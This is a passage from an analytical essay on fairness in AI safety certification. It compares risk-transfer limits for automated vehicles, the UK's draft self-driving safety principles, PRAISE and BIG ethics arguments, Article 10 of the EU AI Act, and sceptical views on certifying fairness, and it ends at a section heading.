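This order of steps captures the second view well, but the Swiss calculation has a weakness. The engineers calculate a passenger's individual risk by dividing total passenger risk by the average number of heavy users. A hazard that falls mainly on passengers in wheelchairs would be averaged over all commuters and might not show up in the result. A cap per person therefore protects a group only if someone has calculated that group's risk separately.

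HSE deals with this by using "hypothetical persons". Assessors describe imaginary people in a fixed relation to the hazard, usually at least one for each exposed population, instead of calculating the risk to every real individual. For radiation from a nuclear plant, HSE's examples are a child who is always in the nearest house, someone who eats a great deal of the most contaminated local food, and someone who stands at the point of highest dose throughout a release. If the measures that protect the hypothetical person do not protect actual people, HSE may demand stricter measures. A safety assessor who asks how a braking system performs for children is doing much the same thing.

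The road-vehicle standards allow manufacturers to choose a rule that considers how risk is distributed among people or one that ignores it. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that ISO 21448 lists GAMAB, MEM, ALARP and positive risk balance among the grounds for accepting a remaining risk. Positive risk balance means that the automated vehicle causes less harm than human driving, regardless of how that harm is distributed. Betschinske and colleagues read the standard's emergency-braking example as a case of positive risk balance. The analysis distinguishes between the vehicle's hazardous behaviours but not between kinds of victim.

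The arithmetic would allow it. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) gives a method that combines three quantities for each traffic scenario s in the operational design domain: how often the vehicle meets it, how likely a crash then is, and how severe the consequences are. In simplified form,

R = Σ exposure(s) × P(crash | s) × severity(s)

A developer can calculate the share for one group g, R_g, by counting only the harm to that group in each scenario. If every injury belongs to exactly one group, the shares add up to R. The extra work is collecting the data, since few crash or exposure records describe people in enough detail.

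### Risk transfer in automated driving

The fullest statements of this view come from automated driving, mostly in reaction to the principle of positive risk balance. A German ethics commission made this principle prominent in 2017, when it wrote that licensing automated systems is justifiable only if they promise less harm than human driving. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), safety engineer Philip Koopman and law professor William Widen call positive risk balance necessary but insufficient. They imagine automated vehicles that halve road deaths but harm only children getting on or off school buses. They also quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who says a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians may be unacceptable, even though it saves 900 lives overall.

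Unequal protection can take the form of risk transfer, in which net harm falls but harm to a distinguishable group rises compared with a relevant baseline. The groups of concern include children, older people, road workers, cyclists, people with mobility restrictions, people with darker skin and wearers of distinctive ethnic clothing. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues more broadly that existing definitions of safety need revision because they concentrate on specifically identified hazards and assume that a person supervises the vehicle.

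Koopman develops the point in an essay, *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*. He objects to any single score, even one that gives extra weight to pedestrians or children, because it lets the safety of one group outweigh that of another. He would instead require a vehicle to meet several constraints, including positive risk balance and "no substantive increase of risk to an identifiable road user demographic".

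Much of Koopman's case is a prediction that the public would not tolerate such a transfer. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish that the public would be right. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy et al., 2020), the report of an expert group that advised the European Commission, supplies a moral argument. It derives one requirement from the duty to do no harm, that automated vehicles must not increase physical harm to road users compared with conventional driving. It derives another from justice, that no category of road user, such as pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or vehicle passengers, should be at greater risk than with conventional driving. Both requirements apply to each new model or update, so a manufacturer could not offset a worse version with the good record of its whole fleet. Less congestion or pollution would not compensate for more injuries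 either.

Under their fifth recommendation, researchers would use collision statistics to find the categories of road user that suffer disproportionate harm for the time they spend on the road. Manufacturers might then have to calibrate vehicles to reduce strong disparities. If cyclists' share of deaths far exceeded their share of road use, for example, a manufacturer might have to show how its vehicles lower cyclists' risk. The recommendation therefore treats the existing distribution of danger as something to correct as well as a baseline.

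An invented example shows how much these tests differ. Suppose a country has 16 million adults and 4 million children, and human drivers kill 100 adult and 20 child pedestrians a year. If type A vehicles replaced human drivers, 40 adults and 24 children would die each year. With type B vehicles, 40 adults and 18 children would die. The table treats children as a category of road user and assumes that adults and children spend equal time near traffic.

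| Test | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Total harm no greater than before (GAMAB or positive risk balance) | Passes: deaths fall from 120 to 64 | Passes: deaths fall from 120 to 58 |
| Nobody above a fixed annual risk (100 in a million for HSE, 10 in a million for Swiss rail passengers) | Passes: the average child's risk is 6 in a million | Passes: the average child's risk is 4.5 in a million |
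| No category worse off than with human drivers (Bonnefon and colleagues, first recommendation) | Fails: child deaths rise from 20 to 24 | Passes: child deaths fall from 20 to 18 |
| Strong disparities reduced (Bonnefon and colleagues, fifth recommendation) | Needs attention: a child's risk is 2.4 times an adult's | Needs attention: a child's risk is 1.8 times an adult's |

The fixed limits from risk regulation would not prevent type A, because the average pedestrian's risk is already well below them with human drivers. Preventing it requires either comparing each group's risk with that group's past risk or setting much stricter limits for this purpose.

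Comparing each group's risk with its past risk can also overlook unequal protection. The emergency braking system from the earlier example misses 5% of children and 2% of adults, but it assists a driver who would otherwise have had no help. Children benefit less than adults but are probably safer than before, so the system transfers no risk to them unless drivers come to rely on it and pay less attention. A rule against risk transfer would therefore allow it. That rule suits vehicles that replace the driver, but driver-assistance systems need a limit on each group's miss rate.

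Refusing type A would also lead to deaths. The vehicles would save 56 lives a year on balance, so each year of delay would mean 60 more adult deaths and four fewer child deaths. Koopman and Widen report Kalra and Groves's (2017) argument that even a modest improvement on human drivers is a reason to deploy sooner. A supporter of the second view can reply that deployment imposes the extra risk on children for other people's benefit, and that regulators already hold imposed risks to a stricter standard, as HSE and the Swiss railways do by a factor of ten. Bonnefon and colleagues would add that respect for dignity forbids sacrificing a person's basic rights for other social goods. These are serious replies, but the 60 deaths still matter. The case for refusal is strongest when the developer can fix the fault in weeks, or when the authority can exclude the places where it matters, such as streets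 around schools. Few people would find it easy to keep refusing if a fix would take ten years.

### From principle to safety case in the UK

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government advisory body, turned the argument into requirements for developers. In the government's *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022), it warned that automated vehicles may make some groups much safer while bringing others no safety gain or new hazards. It wanted regulators to learn who benefits and who is harmed, as well as the number of deaths and injuries per million miles.

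Several of its recommendations would make fairness part of the safety case. The developer would write a "safe and ethical operating concept", a set of constraints on the vehicle's behaviour, and include it in the safety case report. One constraint is that the vehicle must not discriminate unfairly against road users or treat vulnerable ones unfairly. The safety case would also report how well the training data fit the operational design domain and disclose where the system distinguishes between groups such as children and adults. If the developer later reordered the vehicle's priorities in a way that might shift risk between classes of road user, this would count as a significant safety change and require a revised report, even if the total risk stayed the same. After deployment, the regulator would collect data on fairness and safety outcomes, and could withdraw the authorisation or order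 a recall for serious problems that nothing else could fix.

The CDEI did not define a level of acceptable risk for any group. It thought that racial bias might be a smaller problem for these vehicles than for facial recognition, but that training data might include too few wheelchair users. It also recommended that developers never require vulnerable road users to carry or wear anything to make themselves easier to detect. Such a requirement would reduce the disparity by making the people at risk do the work.

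The government has since moved toward a legal standard. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The Act sets two aims for the statement, both concerning overall safety. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads in Great Britain should be safer with them than without them.

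On 17 June 2026, the UK Government published the draft statement for public consultation in *Automated vehicles* (2026). Two of its ten principles concern particular groups. Under principle 6, self-driving vehicles should improve road safety "for all", which includes "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Under principle 7, they should interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision. The draft names pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, children, older adults and disabled people as groups around whom vehicles should be considerate.

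In its 2025 call for evidence, the government proposed a principle on equalities and fairness, concerned with outcomes for different groups such as cyclists and pedestrians. It reports that respondents were largely supportive. None of the ten principles uses the word "fairness", but they keep the substance of the proposal as part of what it means for a vehicle to be safe, which is the second view's central claim.

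The wording is weaker than the expert group's. Bonnefon and colleagues would allow no category to be worse off, whereas principle 6 rules out only a disproportionate increase. The draft does not specify what the increase must be in proportion to. A manufacturer of type A vehicles could argue that four more child deaths are not disproportionate when there are 60 fewer adult deaths. In its commentary, however, the government says that the overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety. If the final text kept "disproportionate" without explaining it, its meaning would be disputed in individual authorisations instead.

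The draft also contains no numerical target. The government explains that early deployments will be too small to show with statistical significance whether vehicles have met one. This would be even harder to show for a single group, which accounts for only some of the collisions. At authorisation, assessors will instead look at how vehicles behave in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads. They could include child-sized or wheelchair-using figures in these tests, but the draft does not require it.

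Evidence from the United States gives some reassurance about the most obvious transfer of risk, from people inside the vehicle to people outside it. The government cites research by Waymo, a driverless taxi operator, covering 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. Waymo reported that its vehicles had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists. Because these categories describe only how people travel, a large fall for pedestrians as a whole could conceal a smaller fall, or even a rise, for children or people in wheelchairs.

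### Pulse oximeters and crash-test dummies

The pulse oximeter, which has no learned components, shows how a safety test can overlook a group for decades. It estimates blood oxygen saturation by shining light through a finger. Skin pigment absorbs some of the light, and many devices read too high on dark skin, so a patient who needs oxygen can appear not to need it. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared oximeter readings with laboratory measurements of arterial blood. When the device showed a reassuring 92% to 96%, the true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients.

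Such devices could still meet the usual accuracy target. In guidance from 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended a study of at least ten people, of whom two, or 15% if that was more, should have dark skin. For a finger clip, the typical target was a root-mean-square error of no more than three percentage points over all participants. Suppose that a device is wrong by two points for eight people with light skin and by four points for two people with dark skin. Its overall error is

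√((8 × 2² + 2 × 4²) / 10) ≈ 2.5 points

and it passes, although its error for the second group exceeds the target. The braking system's overall miss rate hides the children in the same way. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance that recommends 150 or more participants, at least a quarter of them with dark skin, and a comparison of errors across skin tones. FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers, but a company that departs from it has to persuade the agency by other means.

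Crash tests had a different fault. They treated a man as the standard victim. The usual adult dummy represents a man of about 1.75 metres and 78 kilograms. The common female dummy is about 1.5 metres tall, weighs 49 kilograms and is largely a scaled-down version of the male one. In the frontal crash test for US safety ratings, the male dummy is in the driver's seat and the female one is in the passenger seat. Bose, Segui-Gomez and Crandall (2011) estimated that belted female drivers had 47% higher odds of severe injury than belted male drivers in comparable US crashes.

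A later study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, found in 2021 that much of the difference came from the cars and the crashes, since women more often drove smaller, lighter vehicles. A difference in leg injuries remained. An assessor who finds a gap between groups therefore has to compare them in similar conditions before calling it a defect in the product. In 2022 the US road safety regulator estimated that women were about 18% more likely than men to die in a similar impact in cars of model years up to 2009, but about 6% more likely in those from 2010 to 2020. This suggests that better belts and airbags can narrow such a gap.

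Both problems can be fixed with ordinary safety engineering, by recruiting more people with dark skin in one case and building a dummy with a woman's body in the other. Neither fix requires the assessor to take a position on social justice, but somebody first had to decide that the group deserved a separate result.

### The worst-served group

Critics answer that if people are divided finely enough, by age, height, clothing and gait, every system will have an above-average miss rate for some group, if only by chance. A rule against unequal protection would then forbid every product.

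This is a good argument against requiring exact equality, but it does not apply to a per-group limit, which a detector can meet for both adults and children while still performing worse for children. A ban on risk transfer can also be met without equality, because every group can gain while some gain more than others. Neither rule rewards a developer for detecting adults less well, as a simple parity requirement might.

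The harder part of the criticism is deciding which groups to test. A certifier cannot test every possible group, and a developer who chooses the groups may leave out inconvenient ones. Risk regulation offers a workable approach, though not a formula. HSE asks for enough hypothetical persons to protect everyone exposed, and adds one where people encounter the hazard differently or are particularly vulnerable to it. By that standard, a pedestrian detector should be tested on children and wheelchair users, who are foreseeable on the road and look different on camera, but not separately on left-handed adults. Koopman's "risk hot spot", a pattern of incidents with a common characteristic, helps extend the list once the vehicles are in service. The case for testing by skin tone or clothing depends on evidence that detectors perform differently across these groups, which researchers have begun to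 collect.

Setting the limit also requires judgement. If children are physically harder to detect, a single limit for everyone will be either easy to meet for adults or very hard to meet for children. Under HSE's framework, a certifier could treat the limit as a ceiling and require the developer to reduce risk further wherever that is reasonably practicable. The certifier would then have a reason to ask why a detector misses 2% of children but only 1% of adults, even if both rates are under the limit. If more training images of children would cheaply lower the miss rate for children, the developer should collect them. But below the ceiling the developer weighs cost against benefit, and where adults far outnumber children on the road, spending the same money on improving detection of adults may prevent more deaths.

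## The view that fairness needs its own argument beside the safety case

An ordinary safety case has no obvious place for a developer to explain a choice between fewer total injuries and a smaller gap between groups. Holders of the third view want to add one. They treat safety and fairness as separate goals, expect a full argument for each, and ask the developer to state how much of one it gave up for the other.

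A separate fairness argument can also cover unfairness that injures nobody. If wheelchair users cannot board a driverless taxi, the service is unfair to them even though the taxi poses no danger to them. A certifier who looked only at physical risk would have no reason to mention the problem.

### How PRAISE builds an ethics argument

The most detailed proposal is PRAISE (principles-based ethics assurance), a template presented by Porter, Habli and colleagues in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022). They adapt the safety case to support the broader claim that using a system will be ethically acceptable for its intended purpose and in its intended context. They call a system ethically acceptable if nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. The test requires a reasonable objection because somebody will object to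 almost any decision.

Four principles from medical ethics support the claim: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (doing no unjustified harm), respect for human autonomy, and justice. A fifth, transparency, helps people check the other four. Non-maleficence covers safety as well as psychological harm, loss of privacy and discrimination, so safety is one part of ethics in this scheme. Justice has priority and directly supports the top claim. It requires that benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy be distributed fairly among everyone affected.

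The running example is a fleet of driverless taxis that carries passengers from a city's main railway station to destinations in an area five miles wide. The team writing the argument first lists the groups that might benefit, such as passengers, pedestrians, residents, the operator and the city council. It records what kind of benefit each group might get, how likely the benefit is and how much it matters to that group, and plans how to check that the benefit lasts. The team needs evidence that a benefit is likely, because a hypothetical benefit cannot justify a real risk.

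The team then does the same for harms, using severity instead of importance. The taxis might hit pedestrians, detect some people poorly because the training data included too few of them, film residents without their consent or put local taxi drivers out of work. The team next considers limits on people's autonomy. People should be free from manipulation and deception, able to consent or opt out, and able to stop a taxi that malfunctions. Pedestrians cannot each give consent, so Porter and colleagues would let a trusted regulator give it for them.

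Each stage produces a table, which the authors call a matrix, showing what every group gains, risks or gives up. The justice argument takes the three tables together and has three steps:

1. The team removes unacceptable combinations of roles. No group may bear only risk, and a group that bears risk for a minimal benefit must receive compensation. If the team cannot arrange this, the working assumption is that nobody should deploy the system.
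2. The team checks that the system would not entrench existing inequalities. For example, residents on low incomes might have to travel further to find affordable transport once the taxis arrive.
3. Those affected, or representatives they trust, meet a team from several disciplines and try to agree on the distribution that remains.

The third step uses reflective equilibrium, the method the philosopher John Rawls used to derive principles of justice. The participants move back and forth between their intuitions about the case, ethical principles, and technical, financial and legal considerations. They adjust the plan until everyone can endorse it without making an unpalatable compromise. In the taxi example, the council might agree to publish air-quality data and reconsider the service if air quality fell below an agreed threshold, and the displaced drivers might receive retraining.

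The method can identify people whom a comparison of error rates would overlook. In the emergency braking example, a developer who compared miss rates for adults and children would not consider the occupants of the car behind. They may be injured when the system brakes unnecessarily, and the PRAISE tables would show them as a group that bears a risk for minimal benefit.

But PRAISE is also more permissive than a ban on risk transfer. A vehicle like type A in the earlier example, which reduces total deaths but kills more children than human drivers do, would fail the European expert group's test whatever its other benefits. Under PRAISE, the vehicle would pass the first step for children if they gained enough in other ways, such as from cleaner air or safer routes to school. It might still fail the second or third step, but a developer could not predict from the template whether it would.

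Porter and colleagues acknowledge that methods for measuring several of the quantities are missing, particularly for harm that is not physical and for limits on autonomy. They had not yet applied the template to a real system. They also leave open who should be on the list of affected people, and mention miners, future generations and the workers who label training images. These are serious gaps for certification because an assessor has to know when the evidence is complete.

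### How a trade-off moves through the BIG argument

An ethics argument could easily remain a separate document that engineers never read. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, try to prevent this by joining PRAISE to the technical arguments. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The ethics argument is at the top, and one or more system safety arguments support it. Each of these covers a whole system, such as a vehicle, in its surroundings, along with its backup equipment, monitoring and human oversight. Arguments about individual models sit below them. For a model with a specific purpose, such as recognising pedestrians, the developer builds the argument with AMLAS, the York method for learned components. General-purpose models, such as large language models, have their own type of argument.

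The safety case is therefore one of the supports of the ethics argument. A developer could complete it and still fail to justify deployment.

The layers work together through traceability, an unbroken chain from a possible harm to a safety requirement, then to the measurements and data that show whether the model meets it. Habli and colleagues illustrate this with a model that recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden large change of dose can be dangerous. Clinicians had made such changes in 3% of cases, but the model recommended them in 35%. The researchers added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

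λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

The term is zero for changes of up to 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute and grows as changes exceed that limit, and λ sets its weight. They also replaced one of the model's inputs with the relative change in dose. After retraining, the model recommended sudden large changes in 8% of cases.

This example concerns only safety, but a decision about fairness could follow the same path. Suppose the participants in the justice argument decide that the braking system may miss no more than 2.5% of children. In the system argument, engineers would work out how much of this the camera must achieve and how much a radar could contribute. In the model argument, the camera's share would become a requirement on the detector and on the number of images of children in its training data.

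Results for the component also have to feed back into the system argument. If the retrained detector met the new limit but caused more unnecessary braking, the system argument would include an increased hazard for the car behind. The table of remaining risks would change, and the participants would need to reconsider their decision. Without the links, the team that trained the model might make this trade-off by adjusting a threshold without anyone responsible for the vehicle knowing.

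Testing can also reveal groups that nobody listed in advance. Habli and colleagues note that legal lists of protected characteristics are often too coarse to identify people who belong to a rare combination of groups. They describe a method that scores each sample by how common it is, since a model is more likely to misclassify unusual ones. Developers then look for features that the unusual samples share and collect or generate more data of that kind. For example, a pedestrian detector's data might include enough images of children and enough of wheelchair users, but few of children in wheelchairs.

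The same work acknowledges two problems that weaken the case for extending the method. Few practical techniques exist for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements, and critics of safety cases point out that robust evidence of their effectiveness is lacking, even after six decades of use. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, a review showed how a safety case can degenerate into a paper exercise. An ethics argument would run the same risk, and its evidence would be harder to check.

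### Safety and discrimination in Article 10 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act combines safety and fairness in one duty, which applies to "high-risk" systems, including AI used as a safety component of certain regulated products. The official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 10* requires developers to examine their data for possible biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, have a negative impact on fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The next point, which Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* also reproduces, requires measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases.

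Any one of the three effects is enough, so a bias that led to unlawful discrimination would count even if it made nobody less safe. EASA's objective on unfair bias, by contrast, covers only effects on performance and safety. Article 10 does not, however, set a maximum gap between groups or specify which goal takes priority if a measure against discrimination increases the risk of injury.

The duty is not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left this part of Article 10 unchanged, although it moved the rules on using sensitive personal data to correct bias into a separate article. It also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists individually, such as certain systems in employment, and from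 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

How the Act applies to a product depends largely on which section of its first annex contains the relevant law. Section A includes the law on medical devices, so software that checks mammograms for tumours will generally have to meet Article 10 as part of the assessment it already needs as a medical device. The 2026 regulation allows the Commission to relax individual requirements where a product law gives at least equivalent protection, and requires it to specify these cases by 2 August 2027.

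Section B includes the laws on civil aviation and motor vehicles. Only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly to these products, and Article 10 is not among them. Aircraft and cars already had detailed approval systems with their own authorities, and legislators did not want a second system to interfere with the first. Instead, they amended the sector laws so that the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts detailed rules on AI safety components for aircraft or cars.

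The 2026 regulation extended this duty to seven more articles of the aviation law, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* sets out. It also moved machinery from Section A to Section B, but on stricter terms. The Commission must add requirements to the machinery law that reflect those of the AI Act, provide a consistent level of protection and apply by 2 August 2028. Aircraft and cars have no such deadline or guarantee of consistent protection. Under this route, a carmaker will have to examine its pedestrian detector for discriminatory bias only if the vehicle rules repeat that requirement.

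Under the machinery law, the Commission has to write the new provisions as health and safety requirements, so it is not obvious how they could include a duty to look for discrimination that causes no physical harm.

### The unfinished European standard on bias

Article 10 requires developers to look for bias but doesn't specify how, and harmonised standards are supposed to supply the details. If a developer follows such a standard, the law presumes that its system meets the corresponding requirements. The standards are late, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The Commission requested them from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, and the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

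One of those is prEN 18283, on managing bias. *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, dates the English draft November 2026. The standard is meant to cover bias in data and bias from an algorithm's design. For the purposes of the AI Act, its scope includes any bias that the provider and the deployer do not want, judged by their own specifications for the system. That gives the developer considerable influence over what counts as bias. If a braking system's specification sets only an overall miss rate, a higher miss rate for children does not conflict with it. The reference to the AI Act may prevent such a narrow reading, depending on the requirements in the final text.

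Outsiders may also have less time to object. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure that lets a draft skip the final vote if the public enquiry has a positive result. Comments from the enquiry are then held for the next version. If the bias standard took this route, the first edition might be published with a fault that a disabled people's organisation had already found in the draft.

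Developers already have some guidance. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023) describes ways to measure bias, and its *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TS 12791:2024* (2024) describes ways to reduce it in systems that classify things or predict quantities. Neither is a full standard. *Standardised bias?*, an article in a policy journal, questions whether standards bodies have the legitimacy to settle matters of fundamental rights. This objection is stronger against a standard that sets an acceptable gap between groups than against one that only specifies how developers should measure and report the gap.

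### An audit catalogue that covers both

Some certification bodies have put technical and ethical requirements into a single catalogue. TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company, developed one with Johannes Kepler University Linz and presented it in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The catalogue covers software security, functional requirements, data quality, data protection and ethics. One part, which TÜV Austria intended to make public, contains requirements for the developer, and another contains instructions for the auditor.

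The catalogue would not yet help with a braking system. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) notes that the catalogue's first version is for low-risk applications of supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. The same review describes another catalogue, *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, for AI in public services. Its audit areas include fairness, explainability, data, model development and performance.

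A catalogue is easier to use than PRAISE because an auditor can check one requirement at a time. This is also a weakness when goals compete, because an auditor might confirm that a detector meets its performance target and that its developer has tested for bias without asking whether the developer chose to miss more adults in order to detect more children. The auditor would see that trade-off only if the catalogue had a separate requirement to record it.

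### When the two arguments disagree

A complete safety argument and a complete fairness argument can lead to opposite decisions about the same detector. In the invented test, the original braking detector misses 250 people, made up of 200 of the 10,000 adults (2%) and 50 of the 1,000 children (5%). Suppose a second version misses 265 people, made up of 240 adults (2.4%) and 25 children (2.5%). Both versions meet an overall limit of 2.5%. If the fairness argument allows a gap of one percentage point between adults and children, only the second version passes.

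The developer can satisfy both arguments by choosing the second version. The arguments conflict if the safety case must also show that risk is as low as reasonably practicable, because the original detector misses 15 fewer people in total and already exists. A safety assessor could then object to the second version and a fairness assessor to the original, without either being mistaken.

Somebody has to decide which goal comes first, and the schemes give that task to different people.

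| Scheme | Who ranks the goals | What happens in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| PRAISE | People affected or their trusted representatives, with a multidisciplinary team and an independent party such as an ethicist | Without agreement, the claim that deployment is acceptable lacks support |
| BIG argument | People affected or their representatives, who may include regulators | A decision at the top changes the requirements on the system and the model |
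| AI Act, for medical devices | The manufacturer first, then whoever assesses the product | Both duties remain, with no order of priority in Article 10 |
| EU law on aircraft and cars | The Commission when it writes the rules, then the approval authority | The answer depends on the sector rules |
| TÜV Austria's catalogue | Those who write the requirements, then the auditor | The product may fail one requirement because it meets another |

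Under the AI Act, manufacturers help decide what risk is acceptable. According to DIN's *AI Risk Management*, the draft standard on that subject requires developers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no acceptable level. Two makers of similar devices could therefore rank the same goals differently and both follow the standard.

PRAISE has the most open procedure, but its result can depend on a philosophical choice that few participants would notice. Porter and colleagues take the idea of reasonable rejection from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that people object as individuals and that many small complaints do not add up to a large one. Compared with the original detector, the second version lowers a child's chance of being missed from 5% to 2.5% and raises an adult's from 2% to 2.4%. On this view, a child has the stronger complaint, so the second version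 should be chosen even though it misses more people.

Rawls proposed that participants imagine a "veil of ignorance", behind which they do not know who they are. Porter and colleagues consider this less workable in a real meeting. Rawls thought that people in that position would protect the worst-off, which again favours the second version. But someone behind the veil who wanted only the lowest chance of being missed would choose the original detector, where that chance is 2.27%, compared with 2.41% for the second version. The participants would therefore have to agree on how to reason before choosing a detector.

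They might also fail to agree. The developer could not then use PRAISE to justify deployment, and any lives the system would have saved during the delay would be lost. Porter and colleagues worry instead that wealthy and powerful parties might dominate the discussion, and they rely on the independent party and adequate representation of vulnerable groups to prevent this. Neither safeguard includes a deadline or a casting vote for cases where the parties cannot agree.

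A regulator could avoid much of this by setting a per-group limit in advance that takes precedence over any reduction in the total. A limit of 2.5% would settle the choice in favour of the second version. For physical injury, a separate fairness argument would then be largely redundant, because the safety case would already contain the limits and test results for each group.

The separate argument is most useful for problems that cause no physical injury, such as inaccessible taxis, lost jobs and intrusive cameras. Safety authorities usually have the least power to refuse approval over these same problems. Legislators can extend that power, as the AI Act does in part for medical devices from August 2028. For cars and aircraft, the approval authority might for now have no power to act on an ethics argument that a safe system is unacceptable.

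## The view that fairness cannot or should not be certified

Some sceptics doubt that an assessor could judge a fairness argument, even with full legal power to act on it. Others think an assessor could judge it, but expect the certificate to do more harm than good. Many sceptics take unfair bias seriously but object to a third party inspecting a component and certifying it as fair.

### Components and the settings they work in

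The best-known case for doubting that fairness can be certified is *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, by Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019). Engineers work by abstraction, treating a component as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring most of what lies outside it. Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness is a property of the whole system, including the people who use the component, so engineers cannot establish it by examining the component alone. One of their examples is software that estimates for a judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Even if the software's scores are fair by some measure, defendants' treatment depends on when judges follow or overrule the scores.

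Selbst and colleagues call this mistake the framing trap and describe four more. Developers may reuse a component in a setting where its assumptions fail. They may expect a formula to capture the full meaning of fairness, which is partly procedural and open to dispute. They may overlook how people change their behaviour in response to the technology, or forget that the best remedy may not be technology.

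The emergency braking system from the earlier examples could suffer from most of these problems. Its second version missed almost equal shares of adults (2.4%) and children (2.5%). Drivers might brake in time for 90% of the adults the detector misses but only 70% of the children, who run out with less warning. The detector and driver together would then fail to brake in time for 0.24% of adults and 0.75% of children, so a child would face about three times an adult's risk. Drivers might also pay less attention near schools once they trusted the brakes, and a lower speed limit there might protect children better than any detector.

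Figures from Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, show how much people can change a model's results. Medicare has been testing AI that reviews requests for treatment. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). An assessor who compared the AI's approval rates for two groups of patients would not have known the final rate for either group.

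All this counts more against certifying a component in isolation than against certification itself. Safety engineers also have to account for drivers and backup sensors, so they derive a component's requirements from the hazards of the whole system. In the braking example, they could require that the detector and driver together fail no more than 0.24% of children, which would allow the detector to miss no more than 0.8%. This calculation needs an estimate of how drivers behave, as does ordinary safety analysis.

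Disagreement about values is harder to resolve through engineering. In a white paper on certifying fairness, the Austrian research centre Know-Center imagines an employer with applications from 10 women and 50 men. Accepting ten of each would seem unfair to most people. Accepting two women and ten men would give both groups the same chance, but it might be wrong if their qualifications differed, and that difference might itself be due to discrimination. Ideas of fairness also vary between countries and change over time. Know-Center concludes that certifying something as simply "fair" is almost impossible. It adds that the usual statistical measures do not match how European judges assess discrimination, so a product could pass a fairness test and still be found discriminatory in court.

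The sceptics' examples come mostly from courts and employment, and their argument from values is weaker for components that detect people in danger. Pedestrians do not compete for detection the way job applicants compete for a limited number of places. Nobody disputes that missing fewer children is better, all else being equal. People may still disagree about how large a gap between children and adults to allow, or about accepting more missed adults in exchange, but they disagree much less than they do about hiring.

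### Schemes built for conventional software

Certifiers of conventional software have long dealt with properties other than correct function, such as confidentiality and reliability, so they might seem well placed to add fairness. Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Certification of Machine Learning-Based Distributed Systems*, explain why they cannot simply do so. They write a conventional certification model as

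CM = ⟨p, ToC, E⟩

where p is the property, ToC is the target of certification, such as a cloud service, and E is the method of collecting evidence, such as a set of tests. A certification authority defines all three. An accredited laboratory then collects the evidence that may support a certificate.

A learned model makes it harder to define the property being certified, define the target and collect evidence. In conventional software, the property can be a name with settings attached, such as confidentiality by means of a particular encryption algorithm, and a tester can confirm that the algorithm is present. Fairness needs a statistical definition, and researchers have proposed more than 20, some of which conflict. The target should be a list of components with clear boundaries, but a model's behaviour also depends on its training data and the surrounding system. Evidence usually comes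 from tests that connect to a service's interfaces and track its behaviour over time, which is difficult with an opaque model. Anisetti and colleagues add that an assessor would have to examine the model, the whole chain of data processing and the infrastructure in which the model runs.

They propose to replace the single certification model with three, covering the training data, the training process and the finished model. They tested the third on a model that sets bail, trained on Connecticut records of people awaiting trial. For every case in the test set, they generated artificial copies with each combination of race and gender, and measured how much the predicted bail varied. The variance was 220,656,800 and their limit was 200, so they refused the certificate. If the amounts are in dollars, the standard deviation was nearly $15,000, compared with a limit of about $14.

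A fairness test can therefore fail a product by a wide margin, but a developer could easily defeat this one by removing race and gender from the model's inputs. The model would then receive identical inputs for the artificial copies, so the variance would be zero and the model would pass. It could still set higher bail for one race if the remaining inputs, such as the alleged offence, differed between races.

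### How developers can pass a known test

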